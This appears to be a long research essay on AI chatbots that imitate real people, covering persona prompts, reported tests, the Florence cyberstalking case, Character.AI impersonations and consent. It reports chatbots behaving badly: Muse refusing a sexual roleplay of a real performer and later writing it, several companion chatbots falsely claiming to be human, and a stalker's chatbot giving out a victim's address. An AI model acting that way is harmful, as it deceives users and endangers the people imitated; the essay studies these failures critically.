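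A better test would send the same set of requests to each current model many times and vary one feature at a time, such as whether the target is famous, whether the user mentions consent, or whether the purpose is harmless or fraudulent. It would also need harmless requests, including Ruth's farewell chatbot, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The providers' terms may discourage outsiders from running such a test. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone deliberately instructs a model to produce harmful output.

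Models refuse some related requests, as several did when Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked them for facts about named computer scientists. But the user of a persona prompt supplies facts instead of asking for them, so a model trained to protect people from being looked up may still comply when asked to speak as the person described.

### Muse and a real performer

The newest evidence on refusals is a November 2026 news report for 404 Media, *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026). It describes a test in which the adult performer Vanniall asked Muse to play her. Fans had told her that they "practised" talking to her with chatbots, and she wanted to see what those conversations looked like. She wrote as a fan who hoped to meet Vanniall at a convention.

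Muse agreed to play Vanniall in a friendly meeting. When the request became sexual, it refused, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." Later in the same experiment, it wrote the sexual scene anyway, and its version of Vanniall welcomed every advance. At a recent convention, the real Vanniall had met a fan who would not let go of her until she threatened to call security.

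Cole repeated the test and reports a similar result. Neither tester counted attempts, so the tests don't establish how often Muse complies after refusing. But they do show that a chatbot can refuse early in a conversation and comply later, so a study that records only the first reply could make it look safer than it is. *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* (Cole, 2026) reports that Muse later said it had known it was crossing a line. This statement is poor evidence of what happened in the model earlier, because it is just another generated reply.

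In October, before Cole's report, Meta defended sexual chat on Muse to the magazine *Wired*. 林 reports that one spokesperson said adults could choose such conversations, and another said a private chat with an AI differs from promoting sexual services on a social network. Both were responding about adult chat in general. Their answers rely on the user's consent and don't address the person the chatbot is playing.

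Vanniall calls herself "a public figure with a public schedule" and has more than 100,000 Instagram followers. Muse described her from public sources before the roleplay began, so it had plenty of evidence that she was real, and it called her a real person when it refused. With a private individual, the model might have no such evidence unless the user supplied it, and so might not have refused even at first. JanitorAI's rule, which treats sex workers like private individuals for this purpose, would also have given Vanniall more protection than her public profile gave her on Muse.

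Nobody in these conversations was deceived about who was talking, so a notice that the chatbot was an AI would not have helped. Vanniall objected that the imitation gave someone who was asking how to talk to women a false idea of how she, or any woman, would respond.

### Chatbots that claim to be human

In early November 2026, Phillips asked seven companion chatbots whether they were human. Five falsely claimed that they were, with varying degrees of confidence. She published the replies in *The Ticker Tape*, an article for the Foundation for Information Policy Research in Britain.

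Of the five chatbots that claimed to be human, two were on Character.AI. One, a time traveller, answered "Yes, I am", and the other, a character called Oscar Wilde, said he was "quite human". A time traveller on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human. A Nomi chatbot said it "definitely" thought it was human, but when Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, it could not say whether it was one itself. One Nastia chatbot said it was "fully flesh and blood", while another said it had no body and existed only digitally. Pi, a general companion with no fictional role, said it was an AI.

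The contrast between the two Nastia chatbots is the most informative result because it suggests that the responses depended on the character and not only on the company. Diep also found gaps between roles played by the same model. But seven chatbots are too few to estimate a rate, and Phillips chose the exchanges to open an article about the industry's risks, so they may not be typical.

The five claims are not equally misleading. Someone who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900, is unlikely to take him for a living man, and a chatbot playing a time traveller could reasonably treat "are you human?" as a question within the story. The Nastia chatbot that claimed to be flesh and blood went on to joke about "sketchy characters", as an ordinary person might in a text message, so its reply gave the user no sign that the claim was fiction. That reply is also the closest of the seven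 to an imitation of a private individual, which is meant to sound ordinary.

TechRound summarises an earlier investigation in which Reuters tested chatbots on Meta's platforms over several weeks. Dozens of them impersonated celebrities without permission, and many insisted that they were the real actor or musician. Meta told Reuters that the chatbots should not have produced sexual content. Users have more reason to doubt that they are chatting with Taylor Swift than with a building manager.

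### A name that matches nothing

One argument holds that services can protect celebrities but not private individuals. A program can check a new character's name against a list of famous people, and the model itself will recognise most of them. A private individual's name is on no such list, and the model cannot distinguish it from an invented one.

Services can identify chatbots that imitate celebrities, but they don't always block them. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* describes a test in which accounts for users aged 14 to 17 could no longer open Character.AI characters based on people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish, while an adult account could still use all of them. Character.AI had evidently identified which characters were based on real people and chosen to hide them only from minors. A filter matching names could also have detected the celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms.

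A persona prompt can contain evidence that the character is a real private individual, even if the service doesn't recognize the name. A user may write that the character is a colleague or a former partner, or may paste in messages with dates, nicknames and references to other people. A better profile tends to contain more of this evidence. A language model can detect it and could ask whether the person has agreed.

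A service can't tell from a prompt's text whether the person it describes exists. Novelists also write character sheets with jobs, habits and sample messages, and a good one looks just like Ruth's profile. Nor can the service tell whether the person consented, since the prompt for Ruth's farewell chatbot would read the same if her colleagues had never asked her. A celebrity's name shows that the person is real, but the service must still decide whether the imitation is satire, fan fiction or abuse.

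Even a fairly accurate program would have trouble, because most user-made characters are presumably fictional. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users create a million characters in a month and that 10,000 of them imitate real private individuals. A program detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 8,000 imitations and 49,500 other characters, so only 14% of its flags are correct:

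8,000 / (8,000 + 49,500) = 0.14

For half of the flags to be correct, the program would have to wrongly flag only about 0.8% of other characters, instead of 5%. A service that removed everything the program flagged would delete about six harmless characters for each imitation. Human moderators who checked the flags would have the same difficulty as the program, because they don't know Ruth.

The true proportion is unknown. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that some Character.AI users create AI versions of real people but gives no number, and there appears to be no published count for any large service. A researcher could count characters with famous names fairly easily. But a researcher, like a filter, would struggle to tell whether a character with an ordinary name is based on a real person, so the count would miss the people about whom least is known. It would also miss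 private characters, which only their creator can see.

### Safeguards that do not need a famous name

Character.AI and Cantina already require permission to imitate a real person, and a service could enforce such a rule by having the target confirm consent through their own account. Ruth could do that in a minute. The check works only after the service knows that a character is a real person, so it is most useful where users upload a message archive or openly set out to copy someone. If the service applied it to every character, novelists would have to prove that their characters are fictional. The check would also give the service identity records for people who may never have wanted to deal with it.

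Reporting relies on the target, who first has to find out about the imitation. Vanniall learned about the imitations from her fans. Ruth could search a public site for her own name, but she could not find a character in a private chat. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a similar problem in a case about a video of a nearly nude woman. Meta said it had no indication that she was "a real person", because she had not reported the video. The Board considered AI-generated impersonation non-consensual by default.

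That principle suits an intimate video better than a written character. If a service applied it to all imitations, it would have to remove a comic chatbot of a town's mayor as soon as the mayor complained. Anthropic's exemption for disclosed parody would protect the chatbot. JanitorAI's rule probably would not, because few mayors are widely recognised celebrities. The rule also makes no exception for imitations that the target has approved. A strict rule saves moderators from judging intentions, but it means Ruth's colleagues could not use JanitorAI for their party.

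Disclosure interferes less with fiction than refusal does, and some laws now require it. A notice in the interface barely disrupts a story, because a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde can stay in character. Having the character say it is an AI is more intrusive, although a model could do so only when the user seems to be asking sincerely, which is roughly the instruction in Diep's added sentence. Both methods inform the person who is chatting, but they don't help someone who receives a copied reply by email, because the notice stays in the app.

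Limits on sharing contact details depend least on knowing who the target is, because a program can recognise the form of a phone number, email address or street address without knowing whose it is. JanitorAI bans sharing all of these without explicit consent, along with a person's workplace or school and their personal conversations. Character.AI's guidelines, as ConductAtlas quotes them, tell users to "keep other people's personal information private". Such limits address one of the worst outcomes, in which a chatbot directs strangers to the target's home, as in the US case against James Florence.

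They also restrict fiction little, since a writer who needs an address can invent one. The ban on personal conversations goes further than the others. It would cover the eight messages Ruth's colleagues pasted in if any of the people in them had not agreed, and a service is no better able to check that than to check whether Ruth is real.

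## Court records and reported cases

The best-documented case of someone using a chatbot to imitate a private individual without permission is the US prosecution of James Florence Jr., an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts. Most other cases appear only in news reports, which usually explain how someone found the chatbot and whether the company removed it, but seldom establish who had talked to it.

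### The case against James Florence

The main source is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). Florence admitted its contents when he pleaded guilty, so it is stronger evidence than a criminal complaint, which contains only accusations. He harassed women he knew from as early as 2008 until his arrest in September 2024. He took over their accounts, opened others in their names, and posted doctored images of them along with their personal details.

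Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he also made at least three chatbots, on two platforms, that used one woman's name, image, and personal and professional details. The statement calls her Victim 1. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, which draws on an affidavit from the time of the arrest, describes the profile in more detail. The profile included the woman's date of birth, education and hobbies, and facts about people close to her. Neither account mentions any messages she had written, so the chatbots may have had no information about how she wrote.

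The investigator who wrote the affidavit reviewed subscriber records for one of the chatbots and spoke to a chatbot administrator, and learned from these what the chatbots could reveal. This is good evidence of how Florence set them up, but not of what happened in the chats. The agreed statement does not give the number of users or record that anyone received the address from a chatbot or went to the house.

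Some secondary accounts make claims that are not in the court document. According to a 2025 headline in The Guardian, Florence used chatbots to lure strangers to the victim's home. That may have been his aim, but the document records no visitor. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 916* dates his use of AI to about 2017. For Victim 1, the document's only entry from that year is a classified ad that Florence wrote as if she had posted it. A later date is also more plausible technically, because CrushOn.ai, one of the two platforms, ran partly on a modified version of Llama, which Meta first released in 2023.

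When police arrested Florence, CrushOn.ai had a rule against images of real people, including people the user knew personally. If that rule was already in force when he made the chatbots, it did not stop him. The other platform, according to the Guardian, was JanitorAI, which now bans characters based on private individuals.

In April 2025, Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. Each stalking count carried up to five years in prison and the possession count up to twenty, according to *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women*, the plea announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. On 23 July, a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release, the same office announced in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*.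 The sentence covers all eight counts, so it doesn't show how seriously the court took his use of chatbots.

### What the chatbots added

Florence had been impersonating women for more than a decade before he used a chatbot to do it. In about 2011, he copied one woman's Facebook account, and men she didn't know soon began writing to her. In 2012, another woman discovered a fake Facebook account that publicly listed her address and phone number. Across all the victims, he used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. When he began using chatbots, he was continuing a campaign that had already combined a false identity with a real address.

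A chatbot imitating a person answers by itself, at any hour and in many conversations at once. It can also answer questions its creator did not anticipate, using the profile it was given where it can and inventing the rest. A false profile page shows every visitor the same text, and the impostor behind it has to answer messages personally or let the conversation end.

A simple calculation shows why the number of conversations matters:

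expected visitors = chats × share who ask for the address × share of those who go there

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 chats, one user in ten asks for the address, and one in a hundred of those who ask goes there. The expected number of visitors is 1, and if users act independently, the chance of at least one visitor is about 63%. Someone who typed every reply himself might manage only 100 chats in the same period, which would reduce that chance to about 10%. He could be far more convincing than the chatbot and still be less dangerous. The court statement does not give the number of chats or either rate for Florence's chatbots, so readers cannot tell from it how much danger the chatbots added.

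Users of these platforms presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot, but they had no easy way to tell whether the woman existed or whether the address was hers. A notice that the character was an AI would not have helped them find out. Some may have assumed that both the woman and the address were fictional, which would have made a visit less likely.

Most of the experiments on imitation measured how much a chatbot sounded like the person it imitated, which hardly mattered here. A friend of Victim 1 might have rejected the chatbot after one sentence, but Florence was offering it to strangers, who did not know how Victim 1 wrote. A chatbot imitating Ruth could likewise endanger her by giving out her real address, even if it failed every test with her colleagues.

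A victim is also less likely to find out what a chatbot has told people than what a public page says about her. She may find the page by searching for her name, or a friend may send her the link. Even if she finds the chatbot, she normally sees only her own conversation with it. She would have to ask the right question to learn that it was giving out her address, and its answer might vary between chats.

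### Characters based on people who had died

On 2 October 2024, Drew Crecente received a Google alert about his daughter, Jennifer Ann Crecente. A former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Someone had used her name and yearbook photo to make a character on Character.AI. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that he emailed the company at once and that his brother Brian wrote about the character on X. The same day, Character.AI replied to Brian's post, saying it was deleting the character because its terms prohibited impersonation.

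The character's biography described Jennifer as a video game journalist, but she had been a high school student. Brian Crecente, who shares her surname, is a former reporter who founded a video game news site. Jennifer's father suspected that an AI had generated the biography and made the mistake. If so, it may have combined facts about the two people, as models sometimes do when they have little data about someone.

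The character received 69 inquiries before its removal, according to The Daily Dot, while popular characters on the service had received more than 20 million. The 69 may be a count of messages, in which case fewer than 69 people used the character. Drew Crecente never talked to it. He was distressed that a company could host, and perhaps profit from, a chatbot with his murdered daughter's name, and he said its inaccuracy was beside the point.

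He also asked the company to block any further attempt to recreate her. Character.AI said it already used blocklists to detect violations. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, objected that the company was waiting for someone to be hurt before it acted on content that plainly broke its rules.

A similar case followed five months later. Megan Garcia was suing Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, when she found a character based on him on Character.AI. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that her lawyers then found several more through a simple search of the app. The lawyers said that the characters tried to imitate his personality and that a call feature offered a version of his voice.

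In *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User*, Harrison Dupré counted at least four characters imitating the boy, each made by a different user. Some of them mocked him. One user described a character as a tribute, but its profile used details from the lawsuit and invited people to play through his story. Character.AI removed the characters after the lawyers and journalists contacted it, and said it was adding to its blocklist to prevent new ones.

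In December 2024, Harrison Dupré had found other characters based on young victims of school shootings, and the company removed only some of them after she reported them. Nolan also mentions characters based on two British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, which the BBC had reported in October 2024.

All these young people were private individuals while they were alive, but news coverage of their deaths gave them a public record. Unlike Ruth, they may be known to a model from its training, and a journalist testing a service knows which of their names to search for. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. It is unclear who will handle complaints about such characters.

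### Colleagues, classmates and former partners

In China, software for imitating colleagues became popular in the spring of 2026. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a free tool called colleague.skill on 30 March. Users give it a colleague's chat logs, emails and work documents, and it produces instructions that make an AI system work and write like that person. According to Jiang's *Colleague Skill*, Zhou built it on a whim in under four hours. Zhou said he wanted to preserve knowledge that would otherwise disappear when someone left a company.

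Chinese coverage often calls this "distilling" a person. In AI research, distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A "skill" is closer to a long persona prompt, because it gives the model instructions without changing its parameters. The tool also includes ready-made personas such as "ByteDance style" and "Alibaba flavor". For a colleague who left few messages, the result might therefore reflect a stereotype of the employer more than the person.

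City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) describes the clearest case of actual use. A gaming company in Shandong province used old chat logs and work documents to make a digital replacement for a human resources specialist who had left. The specialist had agreed and found it "kind of fun". A colleague called the replacement "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that it introduced itself as the digital avatar of a former employee, so it did not deceive the staff. There is no sign that this imitation of a private individual harmed anyone.

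Other developers adapted the idea to bosses, academic supervisors and former partners. The version for former partners uses a WeChat message history to reproduce the way the person talked, including cold one-word replies. In a review that became a meme, one user claimed to have uploaded 20 gigabytes of screenshots and spent 300 dollars, after which the chatbot said that the woman had never loved them. The review may well be a joke. Neither City News Service nor Hou identifies a former partner who objected to a copy or knew of one.

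These reports are better evidence of public interest than of harm. The tool received more than 10,000 GitHub stars in five days, but a star is a kind of bookmark, not evidence that anyone ran the program. Some of the alarm was about jobs. Another developer, Deng Xiaoxian, built a tool that removes the useful knowledge from employees' documents before the employees hand them over, but makes the documents still look complete.

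Well-documented cases of pupils making chatbots of classmates or teachers are hard to find. News about AI bullying in schools is mostly about faked images. A US child protection centre's tip line received reports of 4,700 AI-generated sexual abuse images in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Those figures would not include a chatbot that humiliated a classmate in text.

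### Fraud by text

Evidence that cloned voices deceive people is poor evidence that written imitations do, because a cloned voice or faked video reproduces a sound or face that the victim recognises. A fraudster who had a chatbot write as someone's daughter and ask for money would have to rely on the wording, the personal details and the account that sends the message.

None of the court records or news reports described above involves a chatbot that obtained money by writing as someone the victim knew. Counts of AI incidents can suggest otherwise. A program classified the Florence case in the AI Incident Database under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", so a count of frauds based on that category would include it, even though prosecutors charged the defendant with stalking, not fraud.

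*Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?* (Miraflor, 2026) describes a milder deception that drew attention in August 2026. A TikTok video with more than 860,000 views was about a woman who believed she was chatting with a friend and then found out she had been talking to an AI. The story rests on that video, and it concerns a casual conversation, not a request for money. But if the replies came from the friend's own account, the woman had good reason to trust them even before considering their style.

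Cases of fraud by text may be difficult to document even if they are common. The victim sees only messages, and would probably report that someone had pretended to be a relative, not that a chatbot had. Investigators would need the fraudster's devices or the chatbot company's records to find out who or what wrote the messages. The text alone may not be enough, since AI detectors miss some imitations and a human could also have written the messages, as Jamie Starbuck did in his wife's name.

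The available evidence is therefore mainly about what models can do. For example, Shi and colleagues remark that models would invent an emergency to get money. The evidence does not show whether criminals use models this way or whether the recipients would pay.

### What the reports leave out

The way each case came to light affects what the collection can show.

| Person imitated | Date | How it came to light | Outcome | Source |
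|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim 1 | 2023–2024 | Criminal investigation | Nine-year sentence for all offences | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Jennifer Ann Crecente | October 2024 | Father's Google alert | Company removed the character | The Washington Post |
| Victims of school shootings | December 2024 | Journalist's investigation | Company removed some characters | Harrison Dupré |
| Sewell Setzer III | March 2025 | Mother's discovery and lawyers' search | Company removed the characters | Nolan |
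| Employee in Shandong | April 2026 | Colleague's account to the press | Made with consent, no reported harm | City News Service |

Drew Crecente had set up his alert because he ran a charity in his daughter's name. Garcia's lawyers were already investigating the company. Most people have neither an alert nor a lawyer, and neither would find a character that only its creator can see. Vanniall, the performer in Cole's report on Muse, heard from her fans, but a former partner who practises arguments with a copy of Ruth has no reason to tell her.

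The number of published cases therefore puts almost no limit on the true number. Suppose there are ten published cases. If half of all targets find out, half of those complain publicly, and the press reports half of the complaints, one case in eight is published and the true total is about 80. If the shares are instead one in twenty, one in ten and one in ten, one case in 2,000 is published and the total is about 20,000. These shares are invented, and the reports give no reason to believe one set over the other. Character.AI told Nolan that users made hundreds of thousands of new characters every day, so even the larger total would be a tiny fraction of the characters on that one service.

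Unnoticed cases may also become more common as large services tighten their rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that banned users were moving to small, lightly moderated companion sites, many run by a lone developer. One founder had built his site in three weeks and could read every private conversation on it. A founder with that access might notice that a character was based on a real woman, but the woman would have no way to know the site existed.

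Case reports also can't show what would have happened without a chatbot. People who want to harass someone can use methods that don't require one, like those in the following two cases. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a charge against a New York man accused of posting AI-generated nude images of a student and sending racist messages to student groups in her name. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois reported a four-year sentence for a Chicago man who harassed six women and made a website and social media accounts in one woman's name.

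Florence would almost certainly have harassed Victim 1 without a chatbot, since he had been doing so for years. It is less clear whether fewer strangers would have contacted her. Up to August 2024, she received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from unknown people. The agreed statement describes them as discussing her image and the information about her online, but does not trace any of them to a chatbot. Florence was also posting her name, pictures and address elsewhere while the chatbots were active, so the timing of the messages cannot separate the chatbots' effect from that of his other posts.

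## Consent of the person imitated and of others

The woman in the Florence case had agreed to nothing, and Florence clearly wronged her. An imitation is harder to judge when one person has agreed to it and others have not. Besides the target, people whose words or secrets appear in the target's messages may have a claim to be asked, and so may anyone who chats with the imitation without knowing that it is a machine.

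Ruth agreed to a chatbot that imitates her at her farewell party, and everyone there knows what it is. Her colleagues pasted eight of her messages into the prompt, including one to Grace, who had to cover for Omar: "crikey, omar's at the hospital again, can you do the fire drill". When a guest asks the chatbot who runs the fire drill, it answers that Omar does, when he isn't in hospital. Although Ruth and the guest have no complaint, Omar does, because the chatbot has told a guest about his hospital visits.

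Now suppose Ruth deletes that message and, in her last week, lets the chatbot answer colleagues from her account. Lena writes that she is afraid of losing her job and can't sleep, and gets a kind reply. Ruth has consented and Omar's secret is safe, but Lena has confided in the chatbot believing she was writing to a friend.

| Imitation | The target | People in the messages | The person chatting |
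|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's farewell chatbot | Agreed | Nobody asked Omar | Knew it was a chatbot |
| Ruth's chatbot on her own account | Agreed | Ruth removed Omar's secret | Lena did not know |
| The chatbot in the Personal Imitation Game | Built it himself | 2,949 people had not explicitly agreed | Learned the truth afterwards |
| A former partner's copy, used in private | Never asked | Depends on the messages used | Made it himself |

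*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for AI systems that imitate humans, has terms for most of these people. Besides the target, there is the interactor, who talks to the imitation; the spectator, who only watches; and the operator, who builds or runs it. None of these roles fits Omar, who is easy to overlook because he takes no part in the conversation.

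### What people say about being copied

In the best-known study of people's fears about AI copies of real individuals, *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2023) showed 20 people eight invented scenarios involving such copies. They identified three risks, which one of the researchers lists in The Conversation article *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*. "Doppelgänger-phobia" is the fear that someone will use a copy to exploit or replace the person copied. "Identity fragmentation" is the worry that copies will weaken a person's sense of being a single, unique self. "Living memories" concerns copies of someone the user already knows, which may misrepresent that person or encourage an unhealthy attachment.

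Those participants had to imagine the copies. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about eight possible uses of a clone, such as commenting on friends' posts or turning down awkward invitations. They also built clones of six participants by prompting GPT-4 with each person's own conversations. Each of the six recruited three friends to chat with their clone, then read the transcripts.

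Participants thought clones could be convenient and comforting, but would also make their users seem less authentic and everyone online more suspicious. Surprisingly, people tended to adjust their own behaviour to match the clone, to avoid awkward discrepancies. If that happened outside an interview, Ruth might start saying "crikey" more often because her colleagues had come to expect it.

Interviews like these are good at revealing objections researchers had not thought of, but they can't show how common an objection is. Even if nobody in a random sample of 20 objected, up to about 14% of the population might still object, and neither study used a random sample. The answers also depend on the scenario. In the study by Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, the clones worked for the people they imitated, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would react to a copy made by a former partner.

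A large representative survey would fix the first problem but would not settle what is permissible. If 90% of people were happy for colleagues to imitate them, that would be a reason to expect Ruth to agree, but not a substitute for asking her.

### What the target can object to

Much of the ethical discussion concerns "mimetic models", a term coined by McIlroy-Young and colleagues for models that use one person's data to simulate how that person would act in new situations. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of models that predict the next moves of particular chess players. They also distinguish the form of an imitation, such as the person's style, from its content, which is what the person might say or do. A program that turned any text into Ruth's lower-case style would copy only form. The farewell chatbot also makes up content, and the most concrete objection to it is that it attributes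 to Ruth things she never said.

Ruth can't read the chatbot's answers in advance, so agreeing to the imitation doesn't mean she agrees to everything it will say. If someone asks it whether the firm should cut cleaning staff, it may well give an opinion, and the studies of digital twins suggest that this could easily differ from hers. She could avoid the problem by approving each reply, as people do with letters an assistant drafts, but then the chatbot couldn't answer by itself.

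A broader objection is that people should control their own identity. The strongest version, which would give Ruth a veto over any copy of her, however accurate or well labelled, seems to go too far, because a colleague doesn't need her permission to do an impression of her at the party, and a friend doesn't need it to guess aloud what she would say. A narrower version, that nobody may speak to others *as* Ruth without her agreement, explains why the impression is acceptable and a forged message is not.

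The narrower version does not cover the harm of having one's role taken over. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish systems that stand in for someone who wants to delegate a task from systems that take over someone's role to that person's detriment. The human resources specialist in Shandong had already left her job and was amused by the copy that replaced her. But an employee whose firm built a copy from her messages while she was still negotiating her pay would have a grievance, even if the copy identified itself as a chatbot and never misquoted her.

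A signature may also not be enough to establish consent. The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2024) treat consent as a condition for making what they call digital duplicates. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which discusses their argument, asks what people would need to know before agreeing and whether they could later change their minds. It also raises the possibility that nobody can truly consent to being duplicated, just as nobody can truly consent to slavery. That comparison seems excessive for a chatbot that a firm will delete after a party, but it has more force for a permanent copy that can speak on any subject to anyone. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) points out that, in practice, the company hosting a person's clone may still hold versions derived from it after the person deletes it.

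### An imitation that nobody else sees

*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* also asks whether someone who copied a former partner to keep some form of connection would really need that partner's consent. Suppose that a man describes Ruth, his former partner, to a model on his own computer, chats with it for an evening and deletes everything. Nobody else sees the words attributed to her, nobody mistakes the chatbot for her, and no company receives her messages. He would not have needed her permission to imagine the same conversation.

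People can wrong someone without causing any harm that the person notices. A man who secretly reads Ruth's diary wrongs her even if he never tells anyone and she never finds out. But the diary reader takes information that she chose to keep from him, whereas the former partner uses only what he already knows and adds guesses, which people are generally free to make about each other in private.

The man's purpose matters more than the comparison with a diary. A chess player who practises against a model of her next opponent gains an advantage over a real person, even though that person never sees the model. If the man tries arguments on the imitation until one works, and then uses that argument on Ruth, the private conversation has affected her. Yun and colleagues warn of a related danger, "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect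 them. At the end of their study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values.

Sexual imitation is the hardest case. Vanniall's complaint about Muse's imitation of her again concerned effects outside the chat. Many people would object even without such effects, because the user is making an imitation of a particular person do something she would refuse to do. Anyone who accepts this argument has to explain why a sexual fantasy about her doesn't wrong her in the same way. One possible answer is that a chatbot leaves a record that someone else could find, and that it responds in her name, whereas in a fantasy the user has to imagine her responses.

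The case that the man wrongs Ruth is weak if the conversation is short and non-sexual and he keeps it to himself. But very few imitations meet all these conditions. Most people use online services, so a company processes the profile and may store it, and a better imitation requires more of the messages that Ruth wrote for him alone.

### Other people in the archive

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what went wrong for Omar. It holds that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not simply on whether it is secret. Omar told Ruth about the hospital so that she could arrange cover. He could expect her to tell Grace, but not everyone at a party. The theory also explains why reusing information isn't justified just because he had "already shared" it, or because a message was on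 a public website.

The theory gives less guidance where norms are still forming. People have long shown friends a puzzling text and asked what it meant, and many now ask a chatbot instead. If enough people do this, senders may come to expect it, but a habit that spreads without their knowledge is weak evidence that they accept it. Nissenbaum also judges a new practice by whether it serves the purposes of its setting, and confiding in a friend depends on some confidence about where the words will go.

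The lead author's archive in The Personal Imitation Game includes roughly 265,000 messages written by other people. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that it involves 2,949 people who had not explicitly consented. Many were almost strangers to him, since half of the conversations contained five messages or fewer. Others were former partners or close friends who had told him things in confidence, and some of them had since died.

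Even if the author could have reached everyone still alive, he could not realistically have obtained consent from all of them. If only 1% of the 2,949 people refused, that would be about 29 people. It therefore makes little sense to treat consent as a single decision for the whole archive, and he would have had to remove the conversations of anyone who objected. Even that would be difficult with group chats, because one person's refusal would affect messages from everyone else in the group.

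The team used safeguards instead. Nobody but the author saw the raw messages. He removed names and sensitive conversations before uploading the rest to Google's service, and the team destroyed the processed archive at the end. A facilitator watched every game and could stop it if the chatbot revealed something about a third party, which never happened. These measures reduce the risk of exposure, but they are not consent. *Clones in the Machine* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who clone people still need ethical approval even if they make the data anonymous, because a digital identity remains an extension of the person.

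Removing mentions of other people also makes an imitation worse. Shared memories, such as the author's trip to New Orleans, are among the best evidence of identity, and they involve at least two people. A builder who wants to convince the target's friends therefore has a reason to keep the material that most needs someone else's permission.

### One permission for years of messages

Assembling the author's archive took considerable work, but a commercial assistant can now search one directly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced an Apple Messages plugin on 20 August. On recent Macs, it lets ChatGPT "read and search iMessage, SMS, and RCS conversations" and prepare or send messages. By default, the user must approve the text and recipients before ChatGPT sends anything. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes a similar extension for Claude from March.

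*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune the plugin does not index or upload a user's message history and reads messages only when a request requires them. Conversations with ChatGPT on the desktop stay on the Mac by default. If the user chooses to store one in the cloud, any messages quoted in it are stored there too and may affect what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

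These limits address the fear that OpenAI is copying everyone's texts in bulk, but not the complaint of the other person in the conversation, who receives no notice and can't refuse because only the user is asked for approval. The security expert Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought that was "a little too strong", because the feature is off until the user turns it on, but he still saw a significant risk to what people had regarded as a secure channel.

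Correspondents could always screenshot a message or paste it into a chatbot. OpenAI's Messages plugin makes it practical to search years of conversations at once. It can also summarise whom a user talks to and about what, which The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* considers much more revealing than drafting a text. The plugin is not designed to imitate those people, but finding and copying the messages needed to imitate them is getting easier. *When Agents Learn to Be You*, a study of reusable persona files, points out that turning a message history into such a file concentrates scattered personal details, and that each reuse increases their effect.

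Wellyanto and colleagues propose putting consent controls in the messaging platform, which could notify the other person, let them refuse for one conversation and let them withdraw permission later. These controls would work better for new messages than for old ones, whose senders may have changed their numbers or died. They also wouldn't stop software from reading copies of messages already saved on the user's computer.

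Requiring a correspondent's consent is easier to justify when a user wants to build an imitation from their messages than when the user only wants a chatbot's help reading them. Few senders would expect their words to be used for an imitation, and a user can seldom claim to need one. Requiring consent for all reading would go too far. A woman who searches her messages for evidence of abuse should not have to notify her abuser, let alone ask his permission, and someone with dyslexia may need help to read a long thread.

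### The person who believes it is Ruth

Even if Ruth agrees to be imitated, she can't consent on Lena's behalf to a conversation with a machine. Lena chose what to reveal because she thought she knew who was answering, so her complaint would remain even if Ruth had written every word of the profile and read each reply before it went out.

People already use chatbots this way in their private lives. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an artist's "confession box" in San Francisco in which one person wrote, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." It also covers experiments by Danielle Hass, who found that people felt guilty about using AI for personal messages whether or not they had used AI before, mainly because it seemed dishonest.

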